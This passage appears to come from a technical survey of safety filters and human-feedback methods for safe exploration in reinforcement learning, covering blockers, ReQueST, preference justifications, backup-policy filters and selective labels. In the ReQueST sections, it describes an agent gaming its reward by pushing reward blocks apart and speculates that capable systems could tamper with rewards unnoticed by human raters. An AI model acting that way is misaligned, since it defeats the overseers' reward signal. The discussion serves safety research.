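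In tests by Prakash and colleagues, the blocker trained on the planning agent's data caught an average of 98% of bad actions across four amounts of training data, and the other blocker caught 98.5%. These figures don't support their report that the former caught more on average. The first blocker's advantage was that 83% of its refusals were justified, compared with 63% of the second's.

The evaluation also included a count of catastrophes during training. The combined agent planned at first and then continued with standard learning. Each blocker took over from the human supervisor after at most 1,000 steps.

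| Agent | Catastrophes, simple grid | Catastrophes, Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 162 | 188 |
| Standard, with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Combined | 49 | 100 |
| Combined, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

Planning prevented at least as many catastrophes as blocking, and the two worked best together. On Island Navigation, the blocker prevented only 16% of the standard agent's catastrophes, although both blockers had caught at least 96% of bad actions in testing. The test data may not have resembled the situations the agent met later. The agent may also have attempted more bad actions, since it only had to choose again when blocked.

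### Rating each trial

Blocking works only if someone can recognise a bad action before it takes effect. A person wearing a motorised exoskeleton usually can't tell whether a gait is uncomfortable until they have walked with it. ROIAL, which Li and colleagues built to map wearers' preferences, therefore learns from ratings given after each trial.

The wearer puts each gait into one of four ordered categories. A "very bad" gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it. The wearer disliked a "bad" gait but didn't find it unsafe, would try a "neutral" gait again, and would happily walk with a "good" gait for a long time. The very bad gaits form the region of avoidance, and all the others form the region of interest. The wearer can also say whether the latest gait was better than the one before.

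ROIAL assumes that each gait x has a hidden utility f(x) and that three thresholds, b₁ to b₃, separate the categories. Because people are inconsistent, the model gives each category a probability:

P(category j) = s((bⱼ − f(x))/c) − s((bⱼ₋₁ − f(x))/c)

Here s is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, c measures how inconsistent the ratings are, and the outermost thresholds are minus and plus infinity. Suppose the other thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, c is 0.5, and a gait has a utility of 0.5, in the middle of the "bad" range. Under the model, the wearer would rate it very bad 27% of the time, bad 46%, neutral 22% and good 5%. A single "very bad" rating is therefore weak evidence that a gait belongs in the region of avoidance.

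The ratings show both where the region of avoidance lies and how much the wearer likes the gaits outside it. A rating with four options can carry up to two bits of information, whereas a comparison between two gaits carries at most one.

A GP turns the ratings into a mean utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every gait. The filter admits a gait if

μ(x) + λσ(x) > b₁

The confidence parameter λ sets how cautious the filter is. A negative λ makes it cautious, like SafeOpt's, while a positive λ admits even some gaits that are probably inside the region of avoidance. If the GP model is accurate, λ = −0.45 admits only gaits with at least a 67% chance of being outside the region, and λ = 0.45 admits any gait with a chance above 33%. SafeOpt with β = 2 would require about 98%.

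ROIAL chooses the admitted gait whose rating should reveal the most about the wearer's preferences. The calculation subtracts the uncertainty from the wearer's inconsistency, so ROIAL avoids questions the wearer would struggle to answer.

In simulations on 50 artificial functions, lowering λ led to fewer visits to the region of avoidance. At λ = −0.45, the learner predicted comparisons within the region of interest about as well as a learner with no filter, and predicted ratings there slightly better. It was easier to reduce violations without slowing useful learning because ROIAL only needs to be accurate about acceptable gaits, and an unfiltered learner spends some of its queries on unacceptable ones.

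Each of the three volunteers then tried 40 gaits, out of 1,750 combinations of step length, step duration and two kinds of pelvis movement. The first 30 trained the model and the last 10 tested it. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's rating, but this is a lenient standard, because a prediction of "neutral" is within one category of everything except "very bad". The researchers also left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad. This was easier on the volunteers, but the test could not show how many acceptable gaits the filter would have rejected.

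The trial had no unfiltered comparison, so it doesn't show how many bad gaits the filter prevented. Li and colleagues give λ as 0.45 for the exoskeleton, although −0.45 was the setting that did well in simulation. If the sign is not a misprint, the volunteers walked with the permissive version of the filter.

All three volunteers disliked gaits with the least pelvis movement, but they disagreed about step length and duration. A filter trained on one wearer could be wrong about what another would accept, so each new wearer has to supply at least some of the ratings.

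### Asking about imagined behaviour

Blocking requires the agent to attempt dangerous actions, and rating requires someone to experience them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) avoid both problems in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* by having people judge behaviour that has not happened. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a simulator from recordings of the environment. It then generates short sequences of states and actions, called *trajectories*, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels.

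Each question comes from one of four criteria:

- Uncertainty: the trajectory on which the networks disagree most.
- High predicted reward: the trajectory that the model rates best. If the person calls it neutral or unsafe, the model had a mistaken idea of success that the agent would have exploited.
- Low predicted reward: the trajectory that the model rates worst, which supplies examples of danger that ordinary behaviour rarely produces.
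- Novelty: the trajectory least like those already labelled.

The third criterion affects how much human supervision is needed. A person watching a careful agent may have to view 100,000 observations to see one dangerous example, but a simulator can produce such examples on request.

A purely informative trajectory may be nonsense, such as a blurred image that nobody could label. ReQueST therefore searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

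J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is the score on one of the four criteria, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the simulator, and λ now sets how realistic the questions must be. In a car-racing game, only strictly realistic questions worked well. In a simple navigation task, the method needed questions about places that the agent could not have reached in one step.

ReQueST does not refuse actions outright. It converts the labels into rewards, and the agent plans the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total. In the navigation task, a good step was worth 1, an unsafe step −10 and a neutral step 0, so a step's predicted reward was

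P(good) − 10 · P(unsafe)

A step with a 50% chance of being good was worth taking if its chance of being unsafe was 4%, but not if it was 6%. In the racing game, a good step was worth 10 and an unsafe one only −1, to stop the agent from driving too cautiously. The same labels can therefore produce a strict or a lax filter, depending on the values the designer assigns to good and unsafe steps.

### Tests with simulated users

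Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that always gave the correct label. In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, with a trap between it and the goal. ReQueST learned to detect every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never fell into the trap. The baselines received labels only for real trajectories, which rarely came near the trap. They detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

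The task was built to favour hypothetical questions. Its simulator was written by hand, not learned, and the questions could place the agent anywhere on the map. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. The experiment shows that hypothetical questions can reveal a danger that real experience would miss, but it leaves open whether a learned simulator would be good enough.

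The racing game was a better test, because ReQueST had to learn the simulator from recorded images. It again outperformed the baselines, which rarely showed the user unsafe driving. Removing the low-reward questions hurt performance more than removing any of the other three kinds. However, the recordings came from random driving, which may be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing the simulator for many later tasks, so that the random driving is needed only once, or training the simulator on safe demonstrations instead.

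### People in a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) took up the second suggestion and replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena in the first person and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, it received its reward through a pair of blocks, and touching them counted as tampering.

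The data took about 170 hours of work:

- Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arenas as safely as they could. They recorded 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames, which trained the simulator.
- One contractor spent eight hours rating 500 simulated clips. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the lowest value near a danger.
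- Another two hours went on 200 clips that the model had rated especially high or low.

The agent then planned by imagining 128 random sequences of 100 actions and carrying out the first half of the best one.

In the arena without walls, the whole ReQueST process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent, depending on the arena's size. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes while recording trajectories. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. Removing the unsafe recordings made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety, so the agent had not needed those falls to learn.

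The ReQueST agent was safer but performed somewhat worse, collecting two apples on average while the standard agent collected all three. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell in about half its attempts.

The comparison reversed in the task with blocks, where the reward depended on the distance between them. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward and no reason to collect apples. Only ReQueST learned the task, because its reward came from the contractors' judgement and touching the blocks could not change it.

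The type of feedback mattered too. With labels of good, unsafe or neutral instead of curves, the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels contained few examples of success, whereas the curves also rewarded getting closer to an apple.

### What a learned simulator leaves out

Rahtz and colleagues could not test the finished agent in their learned simulator before letting it act, because the simulator was not accurate enough over a whole episode. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. These faults made the clips harder to rate and the plans less reliable. Ten times as much data would probably not have fixed them, since a simulator trained on 100,000 random trajectories still had some of the same faults.

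The team also chose some of the model's settings by running agents in the actual arena and comparing the results. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real application, where each trial run could cause an accident. The reduction in falls therefore depends partly on tests that engineers could not run on a real robot.

Some violations still occurred in deployment. They were more common with the blocks, which were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas on the way to the apples. Planning was so slow that an episode of about 15 seconds took 15 minutes to run on 50 computers in parallel.

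Other tasks may not suit the method. If only a few experts can perform a task safely, as with helicopter aerobatics, contractors can't record it in large numbers. Some dangers also come without warning. A robot approaches the edge of an arena gradually, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator generalises to porcelain ones.

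### Preferences with reasons

When a person only chooses the better of two actions, the learner cannot tell whether the other was slower or deadly. In *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), the agent proposes two actions before it acts in an unfamiliar state. The person chooses between them and also warns the agent if either would be fatal. After a warning, the agent asks about other actions it could have taken, which helps it learn where the danger is without going there.

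One test used simulated answers on a version of Island Navigation, where stepping into the water counts as a death. Ordinary trial-and-error learning caused at least 20 deaths before it found the best route. An earlier method based on preferences averaged 0.07 deaths per run over 1,000 runs. Adding warnings reduced this to 0.04, and extra questions reduced it to 0.02, with about 26 questions before acting in each run. When the agent asked two fewer of these questions, the average rose to 0.13. Eight volunteers also trained a small mobile robot in about five minutes each, but that trial measured time and effort, not safety.

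This method still questions the person while the agent is acting. A later version by much the same team combines reasons with ReQueST's learned simulator. In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues used a racing game in which driving on the grass counted as unsafe. The process has four steps:

1. The simulator learns from 600 recorded drives, most of them safe.
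2. A person drives inside the simulator for about five minutes, deliberately including unsafe manoeuvres.
3. The person looks at 500 pairs of clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person chooses the better one.
4. A model learns rewards from the answers, and the agent uses them to plan its driving in the actual game.

The second step replaces ReQueST's automatic search for questions, which took more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip. The best ReQueST-style model in these tests needed 45 such clips, so the person would have waited about 145 minutes.

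The reason affects learning through the target μ, the probability that the model should give to a preference for the first clip. If the first clip is safe and the second is not, μ is 1. If both are safe and the first is merely better, μ is 0.75. The model calculates its probability from Δ, the difference between the clips' total predicted rewards:

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

For a single pair, the best-fitting difference is Δ = ln(μ/(1 − μ)), where μ is the target. A target of 0.75 gives a difference of 1.1, so the model learns a modest preference for faster driving. A target of 1 has no finite solution, so training keeps pushing the safe and unsafe clips further apart. With ordinary preferences, the target is 1 in both cases, and the model treats driving further as equal in importance to staying off the grass.

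Kazantzidis and colleagues present the priority for safety as a theorem, proving that answers about safety influence the model more strongly during training. This does not guarantee that the finished agent will drive safely.

In ten trials, the agent trained on ordinary preferences spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass and scored 2,423. The agent trained on preferences with reasons stayed off the grass entirely, but this is weak evidence that it would always do so, since an agent with a 26% chance of touching the grass in any one trial would still complete ten clean trials about 5% of the time. It scored 2,097, about 13% less, because it slowed down for bends. Giving reasons added only about half a second to each answer.

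The safety record during training also does not count mistakes made while producing the recordings. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend that the recordings include past failures or controlled unsafe manoeuvres, such as a vehicle gently stopping against foam barriers, so someone must already have made those mistakes or must stage them.

When the team added potholes and other cars, the constraints were harder to satisfy together, and no set of weights eliminated every kind of violation. Lowering the target for grass from 1 to 0.98 was enough to make the agent drive over the grass more often to avoid the cars. By the formula above, a target of 0.98 limits the difference between two clips to about 3.9. Because a collision could push the agent's car into a pothole, giving less weight to collisions could also increase the number of potholes it hit.

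Different kinds of danger may also call for different kinds of question. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues let a robot choose which situation to ask about and what form the answer should take. They use the replies to learn a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

### Errors in the answers

A filter learned from people reproduces their mistakes, but some mistakes matter more than others. In the racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, and the agent trained with reasons still almost entirely avoided the grass. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, the agent was somewhat robust up to an error rate of about 10% and failed above that.

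A second person labelled the same pairs and disagreed with the first on 23% of the safe pairs but only 2% of those involving danger. The agent trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass. People evidently agree about whether a car is on the grass, but the exoskeleton wearers show that they can agree much less when the constraint is comfort.

Careful labelling doesn't help if people can't recognise the danger. Rahtz and colleagues think that for tasks of practical interest at the time, people could probably identify unsafe states or at least the states around them. They doubt this will hold for more capable systems, which might tamper with their own rewards in ways that a person watching a clip would not notice. The person would label such a clip as safe, and the filter would learn to allow the behaviour.

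## Filtering actions when each one affects the next

An action can look harmless to the person who labels it, and to a filter trained on those labels, and still make an accident unavoidable. A Bayesian optimiser can usually return to a known safe setting after any query, but an agent that acts in the world starts each action from wherever the last one left it. Its filter therefore has to account for what the agent will still be able to do afterwards.

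### Recoverable states

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop, so at 20 m/s it needs 25 m. If the wall is 30 m away, the car can still stop in time. If it keeps its speed for one more second, it will be 10 m from the wall and braking can no longer prevent the crash. A filter that only checked each second of driving for a collision would accept that second, because the car hasn't hit anything yet, and there would be no acceptable action left for the next one.

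Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *viable* if at least one policy can very probably avoid failure from there for a set time. Checking every possible policy is rarely practical, so many filters check only one, the backup policy. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, define the *recoverable set* this way:

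C = { x : x₀, …, x_H ∉ F and x_H ∈ T }

Here x₀ is the state x, and x₁ to x_H are the states that follow if the backup policy acts for H steps. F is the set of failure states. T is a set of states in which the backup policy can keep the system forever without failure. For the car, the backup policy is full braking, F contains the states in which the car touches the wall, and T contains those in which it is standing still.

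The recoverable set depends on the backup policy. A car 10 m from the wall might still be able to swerve, which would make its state viable, but the state is not recoverable if the backup policy only brakes. A weak backup therefore causes more false refusals.

### The filter loop

At every step, the filter works as follows:

1. The agent's policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the state that the action would lead to.
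3. It predicts what would happen if the backup policy took over from that state.
4. If the backup would reach T without a failure, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts instead.

Suppose the car chooses an action every 0.2 seconds and its policy always proposes continuing at 20 m/s. When the car is 30 m from the wall, the proposed action would leave it 26 m away, which is enough room to stop, so the filter accepts the action. The next one would leave it 22 m away, which is too close to stop, so the filter rejects it and the car brakes.

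Refusing is safe here because the car already had a complete plan for stopping. After one step of braking, the rest of that plan still works, and once the car is standing still it can stay there. Mootz and colleagues prove more generally that if a state is recoverable, the state after one step of the backup policy is recoverable too. The proof assumes a deterministic system and a backup policy that depends only on the current state.

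It also assumes that the backup works as predicted. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so it would hit the wall even though the filter would refuse the same proposal at 26 m.

A learned filter will also accept some bad actions. If its threshold comes from conformal calibration and it accepts at most a share δ of bad actions, a theorem by Mootz and colleagues shows that the risk of leaving the recoverable set is at most δ, but only for a single step. If 17% of proposals were bad and the filter accepted 2% of those, the risk would be 0.34% per step, or about 18% over 60 independent steps.

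Some systems have no backup policy. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent gather data when no action passes the filter. The filter uses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and falls to zero at its edge, and a GP that predicts how fast each action would change h. It admits an action only if the lower confidence bound on that rate is high enough. If no action qualifies, the agent takes the one with the highest upper bound, measures the result and updates the GP. The filter has a built-in margin, so this exploration starts before the agent reaches the edge.

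Capone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an action will pass the filter again before the agent leaves the safe region. They assume a known bound on the RKHS norm and that every state has an action that would satisfy the condition by a margin. The agent must also measure often enough. The theorem as printed sets a minimum time between measurements, but the argument requires a maximum, so the inequality is probably reversed. They demonstrate the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter.

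### Safety critics

Predicting the backup's whole path requires a model of the system. Around 2020, several teams instead trained neural networks to estimate long-term risk directly. Such a network, called a *safety critic*, estimates whether taking a proposed action in a given state will lead to failure, even many steps later. The estimate can be expressed as a score of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until failure and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a failure 5 steps away scores 0.59, one 20 steps away scores 0.12, and an action that never leads to failure scores 0.

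Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) combined a critic with a second policy. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026), a network trained on existing data approximates the set of safe states and actions, and the agent uses this network to switch between a task policy and a recovery policy. Critics of this kind produced strong results, including on real robots, but they depend on how well the existing data cover the situations the agent will meet, and such data are often scarce where failures are serious.

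### Filters that plan inside a learned model

A learned model of the system lets the agent test dangerous actions without carrying them out. But a policy trained in the model tends to exploit the model's errors. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, recommend treating any move into a region where the model is uncertain as a failure.

Eisele and colleagues' Dyna-SAuR uses several neural networks that each predict the next state, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model is uncertain. A filter trained entirely inside the model learns to avoid both failures and uncertain regions, and replaces a bad action with the nearest one it estimates to be viable. The agent then collects real data under the filter, which improves the model so that the next filter can allow more actions.

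In simulation, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with three other learning methods. It failed at most once in each of ten runs when balancing a pole on a moving cart. On a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it performed about as well as an established safe-learning method, but it soon stopped improving, and a learner without safety measures did better. Dyna-SAuR has no formal guarantee and needs initial data from the real system.

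For each proposed action, *predictive safety filters* search for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to it, avoids failures and ends in a safe resting set. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, which also requires every state the system might pass through to lie where the model is reliable. In simulations of a pendulum, a drone and a cart with a pole, UPSi led to fewer violations than an earlier neural-network filter, with similar rewards. These tests used a simplified version that loses the guarantee, and the team has not tried even that version on hardware because it is still too slow.

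### Limiting the cost of a whole episode

Some methods limit the expected total of an unwanted quantity, such as collisions, over an episode instead of ruling out failure states. This is a weaker requirement because a limit of 10 collisions per episode on average allows nine episodes with none and a tenth with 100.

ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a safe set to whole policies. It keeps every model of the system that is consistent with the data, and counts a policy as safe only if its expected cost stays within the limit under all of them. In the first phase, it repeatedly runs the safe policy that should visit the states where the system's behavior is most uncertain. In the second, it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

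The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every episode's policy stays within the limit and that the learner eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. It requires at least one policy known to be safe, smooth dynamics and a known bound on their RKHS norm. The number of episodes needed may be very large, because its bound contains the sixth power of the episode's length, which grows 64-fold when the length doubles.

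With GP models of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. Versions that ignored the model's uncertainty incurred costs but reached higher rewards. For tasks with camera images, neural networks replaced the GPs, and the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without safety being enforced. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, but on a real robot it would need close supervision.

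Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses it as the backup. Before each action, SOOPER adds two numbers:

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy

The agent takes the action if the cost so far plus the action's estimated future cost is below the limit d. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 10 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 4. Ignoring the discount that the method applies to later costs, an action with an estimated future cost of 5 passes, and one with an estimate of 7 does not. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty, so it tends to fall as the agent gathers data.

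SOOPER also uses the cautious policy to improve learning. When the agent trains in its learned model, each run ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives the reward that policy is expected to earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more on its own.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. ActSafe's guarantee covers only its final policy, so its rewards during exploration can be arbitrarily poor. SOOPER's proof also relies on a known norm bound and on the strong assumption that, from any state, the cautious policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy allowed by the constraint.

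In five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER always stayed within the limit. Of the methods that did, none improved on the cautious policy more. A small remote-controlled race car then learned with SOOPER to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five runs, the car stayed within the limit throughout and ended up with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. SOOPER needs a reset between episodes, so it does not yet suit a machine that has to learn in one continuous run.

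### How far exploration can go

All these methods rely on the same cycle: better data make the model more certain, the filter can then admit more actions, and those actions produce more data. Yang and colleagues ask where this cycle stops.

They describe an uncertain model as a set of possible next states for each combination of state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of such combinations in which every state meets the constraint and every possible next state also belongs to the zone. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore always find another acceptable action. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

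1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore that zone completely, then use the results to rule out as many possible next states as it can, including for actions outside the zone.

Exploration stops when neither step changes anything, which Yang and colleagues call the *equilibrium*. They prove that the zone never shrinks along the way.

They also prove that the zone can grow only if the model becomes more certain about some action outside it. Since all the data come from inside, this requires a smoothness assumption. Yang and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant L, as SafeOpt does, but apply it to the next state. Suppose a known action leads to state s, an untried action is 1 away from that action, and the nearest dangerous state is 2 away from s. If the engineer assumes that L is 1.5, the untried action must lead to a state within 1.5 of s, which rules out the danger.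 If the engineer assumes that L is 3, the next state could be as far as 3 from s, so the filter has to refuse the action.

That assumption can have a drastic effect. In one test, the agent chose the acceleration of an object moving along a line, with whole-number positions and speeds. The true value of L was 1.73. The agent started with exact knowledge of a small region around the resting state. The table shows how much of the largest possible zone it eventually found.

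| Assumed L | Radius of the region known at the start | Rounds until it stopped | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.84% |
| 1.73 | 1 | 2 | 0.44% |

The agent found the whole zone when L was 1.90, but only about a hundredth of it when L was 2.00. The whole-number grid may account for some of this sudden drop, because a limit of 1.9 rules out a next state exactly 2 away and a limit of 2 does not. The size of the region known at the start mattered just as much. Making the model five times as uncertain elsewhere slowed the agent down, but it still found the whole zone.

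Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until the agent can explore usefully, but never below the true value. An engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

On a simulated pendulum, exploration ended after 14 rounds with a zone smaller than the largest possible. The reason could be a real limit on what safe exploration can learn, or the algorithm's approximations. Finding every next state that the data rule out is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm finds only some of them. The tests had no violations, but they covered small, deterministic systems.

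### When safe and unsafe cases look the same

A filter may also reject safe actions because its input lacks a relevant detail. A robot that plans from camera images usually works with a *latent*, a short list of numbers that a neural network called an encoder computes from each image. An encoder trained only to predict what happens next may omit an obstacle from the latent. The filter then receives the same input whether or not the obstacle is there, so it must reject an action in both cases or in neither.

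Mootz and colleagues measure how much caution a latent forces on a filter. They take recorded actions that they have labelled safe or hazardous, and group those with similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose 100 safe actions and 10 hazards fall into four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
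| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 0 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid accepting any hazard only by refusing all of B and C. It then refuses the 50 safe actions in them as well. Refusing A or D would only add to that number, so the minimum is 50%, which is the overlap. The proof for any number of cells is the same. If cell j has aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards, the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ > 0, and the share of safe actions it loses is at least

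overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ > 0) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

The single hazard in B accounts for 30 of the 50 refusals. If the filter were allowed to accept one hazard in ten, it could admit B and refuse only 20% of the safe actions. If a better encoder split B into a cell with 28 safe actions and another with 2 safe actions and the hazard, the overlap would fall to 22% without the filter accepting any hazard.

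The measure depends on cell size. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so a comparison is fair only when all encoders have the same number of cells. A trained classifier can also separate cases within a cell, so the overlap is not a lower limit on what a real filter must reject.

### Three designs compared

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter for a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. The maze contained a randomly placed block that was visible only in the camera image. Each action was a series of five pushes, and the backup policy was to brake. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

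One filter used the planner's own latent, from an encoder trained without safety labels. Another used a latent from an encoder trained on both prediction and safety labels. The third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The team calibrated all three to accept about 2% of hazards, then ran the same planner with each filter for 150 episodes. In 109 of those episodes, the ball could reach the goal without passing the block.

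| Measure | No filter | Planner's latent | Joint training | Separate encoder | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | – | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% | – |
| Safe actions refused | – | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% | 25.9% |
| Block hazards accepted | – | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% | – |
| Reachable goals reached | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% | 74% |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 37% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 3% |
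| Episodes ending in block contact | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The filter with a separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the other two designs, and the planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter. Contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The other designs had even fewer contacts, but largely because they stopped the ball. When the filter used the planner's latent, 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal ended with neither a goal nor a contact.

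To check whether the encoders had kept information about the block, the team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. With the planner's latent, the filter distinguished none of the pairs. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter distinguished 10% of the pairs with joint training and 86% with the separate encoder. The filter on the planner's latent still met its overall limit, accepting 1.8% of hazards, because most hazards evidently didn't depend on the block. It accepted more than one in seven of the hazards that did.

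The overlap explains only part of the difference in refusals. A classifier given the full state, including the block's exact position, refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate encoder's latent. The full state contains everything the filter needs, so the extra refusals must come from how well the classifier learned to use it. A better classifier might also narrow the gap between the three designs. When the filters could accept 20% of hazards, the gap disappeared and all three refused about 4% of safe actions.

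The team trained the planner's encoder and the joint encoder only once each, in one environment, so another training run could change the numbers. The calibration data came from random actions, whereas the planner chooses its actions to reach a goal, so the 2% limit does not strictly apply to the planner's proposals. About 17% of the 180,000 recorded actions were hazards, so collecting the same labels on a real robot would mean about 30,000 collisions.

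## How filtering changes the cost of learning

Training a filter requires collecting labelled failures, such as a robot's collisions, and the filter also rejects some acceptable candidates. Whether it is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how common acceptable candidates are.

### When a filter is worth its cost

Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are acceptable, and a filter passes 80% of these and 10% of the rest. It then passes 24 acceptable candidates and 7 unacceptable ones. If the learner queries only these 31 candidates instead of all 100, violations fall from 70 to 7, and queries per acceptable result fall from 3.3 to 1.3. But the filter also rejects 6 acceptable candidates, which may include the best one.

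The table holds the filter's error rates fixed and varies the share of acceptable candidates. If the filter's mistakes don't depend on a candidate's value, the best candidate has an 80% chance of passing in every row. The last column gives the chance that a learner without a filter would try the best candidate with the same number of random queries.

| Acceptable, out of 100 | Queries with filter | Queries per acceptable result, no filter | Queries per acceptable result, with filter | Acceptable candidates lost | Chance of trying the best at random |
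|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 3.4 | 1 | 13.5% |
| 30 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 6 | 31% |
| 70 | 59 | 1.43 | 1.05 | 14 | 59% |
| 95 | 76.5 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 19 | 76.5% |

In every row, the filter reduces the number of violations per acceptable result by seven-eighths. When 95 candidates are acceptable, there are hardly any violations to prevent, and the filter is barely better than random choice at reaching the best candidate.

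Suppose a chemist needs 20 acceptable results from a large library, and training the filter takes 40 extra queries. Once trained, the filter saves about 330 queries if 5% of the library is acceptable, 41 if 30% is, 7 or 8 if 70% is, and 1 if 95% is. It is clearly worth training only at 5%. But each query saved would have been a violation, so at 70% the filter would still be worth training if avoiding a violation were worth more than about five ordinary queries.

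This may be why a strict filter lengthened Hickman and colleagues' search of a drug library in which most candidates were acceptable, while moderate risk control helped Prinster and colleagues' learner when most of its proposals were failing.

### Labels that never arrive

In a real search, the chemist would not know that the filter passes 80% of acceptable candidates. The laboratory's records would show 31 queries, of which 24 were acceptable and 7 were violations, but not that 6 of the 69 refused candidates were also acceptable.

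Researchers who study lending and hiring call this the problem of *selective labels*. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, a bank finds out whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. Similarly, the job application records used in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) described every applicant but gave outcomes only for those the firm interviewed. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that such data cannot determine a model's average error without further assumptions.

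Retraining on the accepted cases doesn't solve this. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model multiplies a single feature by a positive number and accepts any case that scores zero or more. The model accepts only cases whose feature equals 1, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on these cases favours ever more confident predictions, so the multiplier rises to its maximum, and the refused cases can't provide evidence against it.

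A filter can also become too strict. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) prove in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* that a lender who learns only from accepted applicants will overestimate the typical credit scores of both good and bad borrowers, because the data leave out people with low scores. The lender can then set the threshold too high, which excludes even more low scorers from the next round of data.

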